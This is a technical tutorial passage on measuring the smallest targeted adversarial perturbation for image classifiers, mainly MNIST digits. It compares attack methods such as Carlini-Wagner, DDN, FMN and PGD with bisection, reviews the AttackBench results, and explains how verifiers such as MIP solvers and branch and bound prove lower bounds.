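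Sridhar gives two formulas for this smallest change. The first considers only the true class, so the change it gives may not make the classifier output t. The second makes all the other classes tie just behind t, even those already far behind, which usually takes a larger change than the attacker needs. The true minimum lies between the two.

The same study shows why the limits belong in the definition. Its defence raised the average size of the smallest change from 0.46 to over 4,200. Each attribute lies between 0 and 1, so two valid sets of attributes can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. No attacker could therefore make a change of 4,200. Accuracy also fell from 72.2% to 61.6% with the defence, although the abstract reports a loss of at most 2.2%.

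### What each norm favours on digit images

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which makes ℓ∞ robustness unusually easy to obtain. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 can flip only the 6% in the middle, or about 47 pixels. In the paper's experiments, a network with standard training and rounded inputs was about as robust as the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

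Rounding helps much less under ℓ2 or ℓ0. Pushing ten black pixels just past 0.5 flips all ten and has an ℓ2 size of only 1.6. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the model of Mądry and colleagues was highly susceptible to ℓ2 and ℓ0 perturbations and did little better than simple rounding. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same model with perturbations that were large under ℓ∞ but barely changed how the digits looked.

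A large ℓ∞ budget on grey digits may therefore mean only that the network has learned to apply a threshold. A threshold is less effective on coloured digits, because the gap between ink and background is only half as large for a dimmer ink such as teal.

The norm also determines how large a perturbation is needed to attack the shortcut. Under ℓ∞, recolouring a whole digit takes no larger a perturbation than recolouring one of its brightest pixels. Under ℓ0, recolouring the digit means changing every inked pixel, roughly 140, while a corner patch has only 16 pixels to change. An ℓ0 attack therefore tends to change the patch rather than the colour.

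Converting a budget from one norm to another is rarely informative. For n pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) uses this relation to derive that an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 on MNIST corresponds to an ℓ2 robustness of at most 8.4. The lower limit is 0.3, so the two limits differ by a factor of 28. With three colour channels, the upper limit is 14.5. For models trained and measured under ℓ∞, a separate search under ℓ2 can show whether the robust model's advantage is specific to ℓ∞.

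### Which digits and which targets?

One image with one target is too little evidence to judge a classifier's robustness. Each of the ten source digits has nine possible targets, which gives 90 pairs, and each pair needs several images.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) produced an early version of this table in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. At each step, their attack turns two pixels fully white, chosen to raise the target's score and lower the others. They tried all nine targets for each of 30,000 digits, making 270,000 attempts, and allowed the attack to change up to 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

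The pairs differed considerably. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into something else, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. An average over successful attacks understates the difficulty of a pair with many failures, so Papernot and colleagues defined a hardness measure that takes the success rate τ into account:

$$H(s,t) \;=\; \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

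Here ε(s, t, τ) is the average share of pixels changed when the attack succeeds on a fraction τ of the images. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. They also proposed a way to predict hardness without running the full attack, based on how many pixels would help at the first step. Pairs with fewer such pixels should be harder, and the predictions broadly matched the measured hardness.

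Part of this pattern probably comes from the attack, which can only add ink. That makes it hard to turn a 0 into a 1. Carlini and Wagner's attacks can also remove ink. Their network classified a completely black image as a 1, so an attacker could make it classify any digit as a 1 by erasing the digit. The pixel counts of Papernot and colleagues are also not minimal. On Carlini and Wagner's network, versions of Papernot and colleagues' attack changed 45 to 56 pixels on average for a random target, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16.

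Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images with every target. These are their average perturbation sizes for a network with standard training:

| Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The hardest target needs almost four times as many changed pixels as the easiest, but a perturbation less than twice as large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Among the examples shown, turning a 7 into a 6 is hardest. Later attacks have found smaller perturbations, so these figures are of historical interest rather than a baseline for new models.

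Targets can differ far more on other data. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that attacks on small colour photographs succeeded 95.3% of the time with "bicycle" as the target and 14.6% of the time with "road". These attacks used a different model to construct the perturbation, so the rates are not minimal budgets. The paper suggests that some classes depend on features, such as colour, that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate. If that is right, a large budget for a particular target could be a sign that a model classifying coloured digits relies on colour.

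Filling a full table of digit and target pairs is feasible. With 100 images of each digit and all nine targets, each model needs 9,000 searches, so four kinds of model with ten runs each need 360,000. An experimenter who cannot run that many should choose which pairs to test before seeing any results.

### Image size and the size of the target's region

A class to which the model assigns very few of all possible images might seem much harder to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the size of this region matters surprisingly little. Consider the cube of all possible images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model assigns at least a share V₀ of its volume to every class. Fixing the target then increases the ℓ2 distance within which the theorem guarantees success by only about

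$$\varepsilon_0 \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

This is 0.86 if every class fills a tenth of the cube, and 2.10 if the smallest class fills only a millionth. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so as images grow, the same ℓ2 distance is spread over more pixels and the extra mean squared change tends to zero. At 784 pixels the distance is still substantial, since 0.86 is more than half of the 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner measured for the easiest target.

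The theorem also assumes that the images of a class are not concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, but real images are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this concentration in their own datasets and found that it grew with resolution. With these measurements, the corresponding bound for untargeted attacks was useless because the probability of success it guaranteed fell below zero.

The evidence for real images therefore comes from their experiments. The table shows how many times larger the ℓ2 perturbation had to be for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, at a success rate of 90%. (The paper gives ratios of mean squared error, and these are their square roots.)

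| Images | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1.95 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| Food | 1.89 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.54 | 2.55 |

The ratio fell as resolution increased for seeds and food, but not for the AI-generated pictures. Extending that trend down to MNIST's 28 × 28 pixels would suggest ratios above 2, but Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 figures give only 1.3 for a random target and 1.9 for the hardest. The comparison is rough because the models and averaging methods differ. Still, 1.9 is larger than the factor of 1.6 by which adversarial training increased the ℓ2 perturbation for one of the seed classifiers, so a difference in targets between two models could easily be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

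## Searching for the smallest perturbation with attacks

Computing ε* for a neural network is NP-hard, as Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Experimenters therefore search with attacks, which can only give an upper bound. If an attack finds a change of size 0.20 that makes the classifier read a 3 as an 8, then ε* is at most 0.20. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

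Attacks may overestimate the smallest perturbation by different amounts for different models, which can distort comparisons between them. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran three untargeted attacks on a standard MNIST network and on the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. With DeepFool, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.97 for the standard network and 4.96 for the robust one, a ratio of 2.5. Keeping the smallest of the three results for each image reduced the averages to 1.38 and 1.69, a ratio of 1.2, so most of the robust model's apparent advantage came from DeepFool's failure to find smaller perturbations.

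### Bisection with a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack searches within a preset limit ε for a perturbation that makes the classifier predict the target class. The usual choice is targeted PGD, which takes small steps to reduce the loss for the target class.

Each run either succeeds or fails at its ε, and bisection turns these outcomes into a size. Suppose the source digit is a 3, the target is 8, and the search interval runs from 0 to 0.5. The experimenter first checks that the model does not already answer 8 and that the attack succeeds at 0.5. If it fails there, the interval should be extended to 1, where every possible image is within reach. After that, each run tests the midpoint of the interval. A success lowers the upper end to the midpoint, and a failure raises the lower end. If the attack happens to succeed whenever ε is at least 0.163, the search goes as follows:

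| Halving | ε tested | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | success | 0 to 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.1250 | failure | 0.1250 to 0.2500 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | success | 0.1250 to 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.1563 | failure | 0.1563 to 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.1719 | success | 0.1563 to 0.1719 |
| 6 | 0.1641 | success | 0.1563 to 0.1641 |
| 7 | 0.1602 | failure | 0.1602 to 0.1641 |
| 8 | 0.1621 | failure | 0.1621 to 0.1641 |
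| 9 | 0.1631 | success | 0.1621 to 0.1631 |

Nine halvings reduce the width of the interval to 0.5/2⁹, or just under 0.001. The result to report is the upper end, 0.1631, or the actual size of the last successful perturbation if that is smaller. The lower end, 0.1621, is only a value at which this attack failed, so the true ε* could be smaller still, for example 0.10.

Bisection assumes that an attack which succeeds at one limit also succeeds at every larger one. This can be false even though a larger limit permits all the same perturbations, because the attack may take larger steps and overshoot into a third class, or start from an unlucky point. The fast gradient sign method is an extreme case because it takes a single step of size ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it can fail on some images however large ε is. Carlini and Wagner searched over ε with the same method and reached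 a random target for only 42% of their MNIST digits. An iterative version always succeeded, with an average ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for their own attack.

Several precautions help when success is not monotone. The experimenter should save every successful perturbation with its size, so that it is kept even if the attack later fails at a larger limit. A failure should count only after several random starts, and one extra start can be the best perturbation so far, shrunk to fit the new limit. After the last halving, a few much smaller values are worth testing, such as 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 in the example. If one succeeds, the bisection resumes below it. The step size should also change with ε. Croce and Hein tried six ratios for PGD and chose ε/10 for ℓ∞ and ε/4 for ℓ2.

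### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Bisection needs a new attack for every ε. The attack of Carlini and Wagner instead puts the size of the perturbation and the progress towards the target into one quantity to minimise:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{k\ne t} Z_k(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the other nine, and it is zero when the target's logit is equal or higher. The constant c sets the weight of this gap relative to the size of the perturbation.

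The effect of c is easy to calculate for the linear model with two classes, a gap g of 3.0 and a weight difference v of ℓ2 length 1.4. While the target is behind, the best perturbation is (c/2)v. At c = 1 it has length 0.7 and closes only 0.98 of the gap, so the attack fails. It succeeds once

$$c \;\ge\; \frac{2g}{\|v\|_2^2} \;=\; \frac{2\,(\varepsilon^*_2)^2}{g} \;\approx\; 3.06$$

and the perturbation then has length 2.14, the exact minimum without pixel limits. Raising c further makes no difference in this model. In a real network it does, because a large c makes the first steps reduce f almost regardless of the perturbation's size, and the search can end in a worse place.

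The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always did but gave longer perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c produced a perturbation within 5% of the best one over all values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

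By the formula above, the required c grows with the square of the minimal budget if the gap stays the same. A robust model should therefore need a larger c, and Rony and colleagues found that adversarially trained MNIST models often needed one. The best values of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images. A search that stops at too low a c may work on the standard model and fail on the robust one.

Earlier attacks used cross-entropy in place of f. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, this made the average perturbation for a random target about 25% longer. The gradient of cross-entropy averages about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and rises to about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about a million times too large at the end. The logit gap changes almost linearly during the search, so a single c can work throughout.

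To keep the pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel of x + δ as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. It can also start from several random points around the image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The other norms need different procedures. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient ignores a second pixel that is almost as large, and the search can swing back and forth between the two. The ℓ∞ version replaces the size term with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

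$$\min_\delta\ c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The ℓ∞ attack starts with a threshold of τ = 1 and lowers it by 10% each time all pixel changes are below it. These steps are fairly coarse, since successive thresholds near 0.2 are 0.02 apart. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributed least after each run, until the ℓ2 attack fails with the remaining pixels.

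The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Rony and colleagues counted about 54,000 gradient computations per MNIST image with nine rounds of search over c. With only 100 steps split into four rounds, the attack reached the hardest target for 69.9% of the images.

### Attacks that follow the decision boundary

Minimum-norm attacks look for the closest point on the boundary of the target's region without a separate search over ε or c. Most derive from DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image. It computes the distance to each of the nine boundaries with the linear formula, steps to the nearest, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It reaches a boundary quickly but has no step that moves the result back towards the original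 image.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein adds that pull. At each step it projects both the current point x⁽ⁱ⁾ and the original image x onto the linearised boundary, respecting the pixel limits. Let d⁽ⁱ⁾ and d be the two displacements. The next point is a weighted average:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \operatorname{clip}\Big((1-a)\big(x^{(i)} + \eta\, d^{(i)}\big) + a\,\big(x + \eta\, d\big)\Big)$$

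The weight a is the size of d⁽ⁱ⁾ divided by the combined size of both displacements, capped at 0.1 on MNIST. The factor η = 1.05 moves the point slightly past the boundary. When the model misclassifies the new point, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues, looking for closer examples. At the end it searches the line between the closest example and the original. Further runs start from random points at half the smallest distance found so far.

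With these additions, FAB using 100 starts lowered accuracy to an average of 35.6%, compared with 56.1% for DeepFool. The averages cover 30 combinations of model and ℓ2 limit on MNIST and small colour photographs. Multiplying all logits by a constant does not change FAB's result, whereas PGD with cross-entropy can fail completely on a model with very large logits, a form of gradient masking.

The Brendel-Bethge attack (BB) starts from an image that the model already assigns to the wrong class, uses binary search to find the decision boundary between that image and the original, and then moves along the boundary to reduce the distance to the original.

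### Changing the limit during the attack

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), introduced by Rony and colleagues, in effect combines PGD and bisection in one run. It keeps an ℓ2 limit, initially 1. At each iteration it takes a gradient step of controlled length and rescales the whole perturbation to the current limit. The limit shrinks by 5% if the perturbation already succeeds and grows by 5% otherwise. One increase and one decrease together multiply the limit by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the limit slowly decreases as the perturbation crosses back and forth over the boundary.

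On MNIST, 1,000 iterations of DDN found perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 1.951 over all nine targets and 2.535 for the hardest target. The long Carlini-Wagner search gave 1.948 and 2.537. An untargeted DDN run on 1,000 digits took 15 seconds on one graphics card, and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 857. At those speeds, the 360,000 searches for four kinds of model with ten runs each would take about an hour and a half with DDN and three and a half days with Carlini-Wagner.

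DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, does not need a starting value for the limit. Until the first success, it estimates the limit from the linear formula at the current point:

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{G}{\|\nabla G\|_q}$$

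Here G is the remaining logit gap, and q is the exponent of the dual norm. After the first success, the limit shrinks or grows by a small percentage, as in DDN, but this percentage falls to 0.01% by the end of the run. FMN also projects the perturbation onto the permitted region instead of always stretching it to full size.

Pintor and colleagues tested several attacks with forced targets on a standard MNIST network and on the model of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They tuned the attack settings separately for each image. These are the median perturbation sizes:

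| Attack | ℓ2, standard | ℓ2, robust | ℓ∞, standard | ℓ∞, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.33 | 6.97 | – | – |
| BB | 2.27 | 2.04 | 0.202 | 0.355 |
| DDN | 2.29 | 2.20 | – | – |
| FMN | 2.28 | 1.89 | 0.201 | 0.389 |

The four ℓ2 results differ by less than 3% on the standard network, but on the robust one the largest is more than three times the smallest. FMN shows that the robust model is actually easier to fool under ℓ2 than the standard network. Carlini-Wagner alone (here in a short version, with at most 250 steps for each c) would make it seem three times as hard to fool. Under ℓ∞ the robust model is still harder to fool, but FMN overstates the difference. With one setting for all images, FMN's median on the robust model rises to 0.426, a fifth above BB's best. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images make FMN less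 effective on such models.

More recent attacks include PDPGD, ALMA and σ-zero. PDPGD and ALMA adjust the relative weight of perturbation size and misclassification during a single run. σ-zero replaces the number of changed pixels with a smooth approximation so that it can be reduced using gradients.

### Which attacks accept a forced target?

Some of these attacks cannot measure ε*(x, t) in their published form:

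| Attack | Norms | Forced target | What a forced target requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with bisection | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | yes | count a run as a success only if the answer is t |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | yes | nothing further |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, adaptable to others | no | aim for t at every step and stop only at t |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | no | the same, and move back only after reaching t |
| BB | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | yes | start from an image that the model assigns to t |
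| DDN | ℓ2 | yes | reverse the gradient and check for t |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | yes | use the gap between t and its strongest rival |

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) states that DeepFool cannot be used with a chosen target. A targeted version has to compare t at each step with whichever other class currently has the highest logit. Replacing the nearest boundary with the one between the source digit and t is not enough, because a third class may have the highest logit there.

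FAB is easier to misread because Croce and Hein describe a "targeted version" that aims at the boundary with one chosen class but accepts any misclassification. Aiming at one class saves computation when there are many. APGDt, a targeted variant of PGD with an automatic step size, likewise tries several classes and keeps the best result as an untargeted one. An attack labelled "targeted" in a results table may therefore not have reached its target class.

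The condition on t has to be part of the search, because discarding results with the wrong class afterwards is not always enough. If the target is an 8 and FAB first reaches a 5, it moves back towards the original image and keeps refining the 5, so it may never find the smallest perturbation that gives an 8.

### AttackBench

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they test on different models and allow different amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 20 attacks under the same conditions. Many exist in several software libraries, so there were 102 implementations in all, tested in over 800 configurations. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, although its subtotals for the two datasets add up to 650.)

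The tests used five models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and four for ImageNet. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. A query is one pass through the network to compute either the logits or a gradient. Once an attack reached the limit, the software returned the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack could finish running without improving its result further. The software also saved the best perturbation found during the run, because some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was smaller.

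Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD were run at different values of ε, chosen by a form of bisection. Under ℓ∞, the search began at ε = 1/255, doubled ε after each failure and halved it after each success until both had occurred, and then bisected. The search split the 2,000 queries across ten attack runs, which left about 100 steps for each.

The optimality score compares an attack with the best result of the whole pool. For each image, take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and draw the robustness curve for these minima. Let A* be the area under this curve up to ε₀, the point where accuracy reaches zero, and let A be the area under the curve of the attack being scored. With clean accuracy ρ, the score is

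$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

For example, if the smallest known perturbations of two correctly classified images are 0.1 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.15 and 0.3, then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 0.3, and the two areas equal the average sizes, 0.2 and 0.225. The score is 0.075/0.1, or 75%, although the attack overestimates the average size by only 12.5%. A score of 100% means no attack in the pool did better on any image. All of them may still have missed a smaller perturbation, so the score cannot replace a comparison with proven minima.

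The final ranking averages the scores over the models. These are the best and worst implementations on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Highest score | Second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% | APGD in the ART library, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | BIM in the ART library, 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | BB in the Foolbox library, 32.0% |

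APGD is PGD with an automatic step size, and BIM is the iterative gradient sign method. APGD's high ranks show that a good fixed-budget attack with a search over ε can match attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. Most of the top attacks normalise the gradient and reduce the step size over the iterations.

The ranking is only a guide to choosing attacks for digits, because Cinà and colleagues ran every attack untargeted and included no MNIST models. BB came last under ℓ∞ because it failed on more than half of the images, finding no adversarial example, yet it had found the smallest ℓ∞ perturbations on the robust digit model of Mądry and colleagues.

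Scores often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the ART version scored about 26%. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries at large values of ε before trying smaller ones. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits, which fits Carlini and Wagner's earlier finding. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack also compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two queries instead of one.

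Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three in the main text. The original BB code crashes if any image in a batch lacks an adversarial starting point. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on certain labels, and the ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during projection. Poor default settings are more dangerous than crashes, which an experimenter will notice, because the attack runs normally but returns a budget that is too large. Bisection needs a different ε for each image, and only AdvLib allows this within a batch among the libraries Cinà and colleagues tested.

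### A practical recipe

No single attack in AttackBench reached a score of 100% averaged over the models, so it is better to combine several. *Adversarial Frontiers* does this systematically for a limited number of queries. For a small comparison on digits, the following procedure is enough:

1. Choose at least three attacks that work differently and accept a forced target. Under ℓ∞, these could be PGD or APGD with bisection, FMN, and BB. Under ℓ2, use DDN, FMN and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Use a loss based on logits wherever the software allows it.
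2. Run each attack from the original image, from about ten random points near it, and from several images that the model assigns to the target class. Count the queries separately for each start, so that extra starts do not shorten the search.
3. Give both models the same attacks, starts, range of settings and number of queries. The robust model should determine that number. In the targeted ℓ2 tests of Pintor and colleagues, FMN needed 11 queries to get within 10% of its final result on the standard network and 136 on the robust one. If doubling the queries still lowers the budgets of either model noticeably, double them for both.
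4. Pass every final image through the model again. Check that each pixel lies between 0 and 1 and that the answer is t, and compute the size of the perturbation directly from the two images.
5. For each image and target, keep the smallest successful perturbation from all attacks and starts. If every attack fails, record the result as a failure and treat its size as infinite when computing the median.

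## Proving that no smaller perturbation works

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on ε*. A lower bound requires a proof that no image within a certain distance of the original is classified as the target class, including images that no attack has tried. If a proof rules out all perturbations of size up to 0.0994, and an attack succeeds at 0.1000, then ε* lies between those two values.

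Verifiers are programs that look for these proofs. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an image within the distance that the model classifies as the target. An incomplete verifier is faster but may reach no conclusion.

A single proof can be enough to rank two models on a given image and target class. Suppose an attack makes the standard model predict the target class with a perturbation of size 0.05. If a verifier proves that no perturbation up to that size does the same to the robust model, then the robust model's smallest adversarial perturbation is larger, even if its exact size is unknown.

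### Turning a network into linear constraints

Most verifiers were designed for networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs y = max(z, 0). Under ℓ∞, an image x′ within ε of x gets class t exactly when it satisfies these constraints, with W and b for the weights and biases of each layer and y⁽⁰⁾ = x′:

$$\begin{aligned} &0 \le x'_i \le 1, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon && \text{for every pixel } i \\ &z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} y^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \quad y^{(k)} = \max(z^{(k)}, 0) && \text{for every hidden layer } k \\ &Z_t(x') \ge Z_j(x') && \text{for every class } j \ne t \end{aligned}$$

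Only the maximum is not linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace it with four linear inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values that z can take while the image stays within ε.

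For example, a unit that computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3 gives z = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the first pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest possible z is therefore 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.4, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The last two inequalities become y ≤ 0.6a and y ≤ z + 0.4(1 − a). If a = 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, y must equal z, and y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. In both cases, y = max(z, 0).

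At ε = 0.01, z stays between 0.05 and 0.15, so the unit is always on, y equals z, and no switch is needed. Having fewer switches helps because n switches have 2ⁿ possible settings. Tjeng and colleagues tested a digit network with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained to be provably robust. At ε = 0.1, only 121 units on average could change state, and an image took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 such units and took 136 seconds.

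The last line of the constraints forces the classifier to choose the target digit, which requires all nine inequalities, one for each other digit. *FormuEvo* (2026) requires only that the target's logit reach that of the true class, so its minimum is only a lower bound on ε*, as is the two-class formula for linear models.

A solver can also minimise the size of the perturbation directly. This takes one extra variable for ℓ∞, one per pixel for ℓ1, and a sum of squares as the objective for ℓ2. Running an attack first helps, because the solver then needs to consider only perturbations up to the size the attack found, and the limits l and u need to hold only for those. When Tjeng and colleagues computed these limits over all valid images instead of the permitted region, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

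### Exact bisection

With a complete verifier, bisection gives a bracket for ε* and not just an upper bound. The search starts with 0 as the lower end and the attack's result as the upper end. It halves the interval in the same way as bisection with an attack, but only a proof can raise the lower end. Suppose the attack found 0.1631 and the true ε* is 0.1000:

| Step | ε checked | Result | Remaining interval |
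|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0816 | proof | 0.0816 to 0.1631 |
| 2 | 0.1223 | counterexample | 0.0816 to 0.1223 |
| 3 | 0.1019 | counterexample | 0.0816 to 0.1019 |
| 4 | 0.0917 | proof | 0.0917 to 0.1019 |
| 5 | 0.0968 | proof | 0.0968 to 0.1019 |
| 6 | 0.0994 | proof | 0.0994 to 0.1019 |
| 7 | 0.1007 | counterexample | 0.0994 to 0.1007 |
| 8 | 0.1000 | counterexample | 0.0994 to 0.1000 |

The search stops when the interval is narrower than a preset precision, here 0.001. Unlike an attack, a complete verifier that works correctly cannot find an adversarial example at one limit and miss all of them at a larger one, since the larger region contains every image in the smaller one.

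A timeout leaves the interval unchanged because the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. If the verifier ran out of time at step 5, the experimenter would know only that ε* lies between 0.0917 and 0.1019. Trying a slightly smaller ε may still raise the lower end, because proofs are usually easier for smaller regions. A solver that minimises the perturbation size directly also provides a valid lower bound on ε* when it stops early.

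In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran this bisection to a precision of 0.001, starting from the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They tested ten digits, each with all nine targets, on a network with three layers of 24 hidden units. The search finished in 38 of the 90 cases under ℓ∞, but in only 6 under ℓ1, partly because the ℓ1 encoding needs another ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

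On an adversarially trained version of the network, 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches finished. Averages over all finished searches would cover different cases for the two models, so Carlini and colleagues compared only the cases that finished on both. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation 4.2-fold.

In the finished ℓ∞ cases, the true minimum was on average about 12% below the attack's result, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% below. Starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much, because the gradient often led away from the closest adversarial example. An attack with random starts therefore cannot replace a proof that no smaller perturbation works.

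### From Reluplex to branch and bound

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU units. Its verifier lets a unit's output y temporarily differ from max(z, 0), where z is the unit's input, and repairs such violations one at a time. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has to. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), verifying a single input to such a network could still take a few hours.

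Tjeng and colleagues instead gave their constraints to a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with both continuous and whole-number variables. Their method found minimal targeted perturbations of digits 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

The leading verifiers now use branch and bound. They begin with a relaxation, which replaces each uncertain ReLU with a simpler set of values that contains all the true ones. The usual choice is a triangle:

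$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For the unit above, the third side is y ≤ 0.6z + 0.24. At z = 0, the relaxation allows any y up to 0.24, although the true output is 0.

Suppose two units compute this z, and the source digit leads the target by 0.1 − y₁ + y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ are always equal, the lead is 0.1 for every image. But the relaxation treats the units separately, so at z = 0 it allows y₁ = 0.24 and y₂ = 0. That gives a lead of −0.14, so the relaxation can't prove that the source digit stays ahead.

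Branch and bound then splits the problem by the sign of z. If z is at least 0, both outputs equal z, and if z is negative, both outputs are 0. The lead is 0.1 in both cases, so both are safe and the proof is complete. In a real network, the verifier keeps splitting unresolved cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear program that earlier verifiers solved to compute the bounds for each case. It adds a penalty term for each split, with an adjustable weight β, and computes the bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics card. This made branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster, and the method became part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

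### How large a network can verifiers handle?

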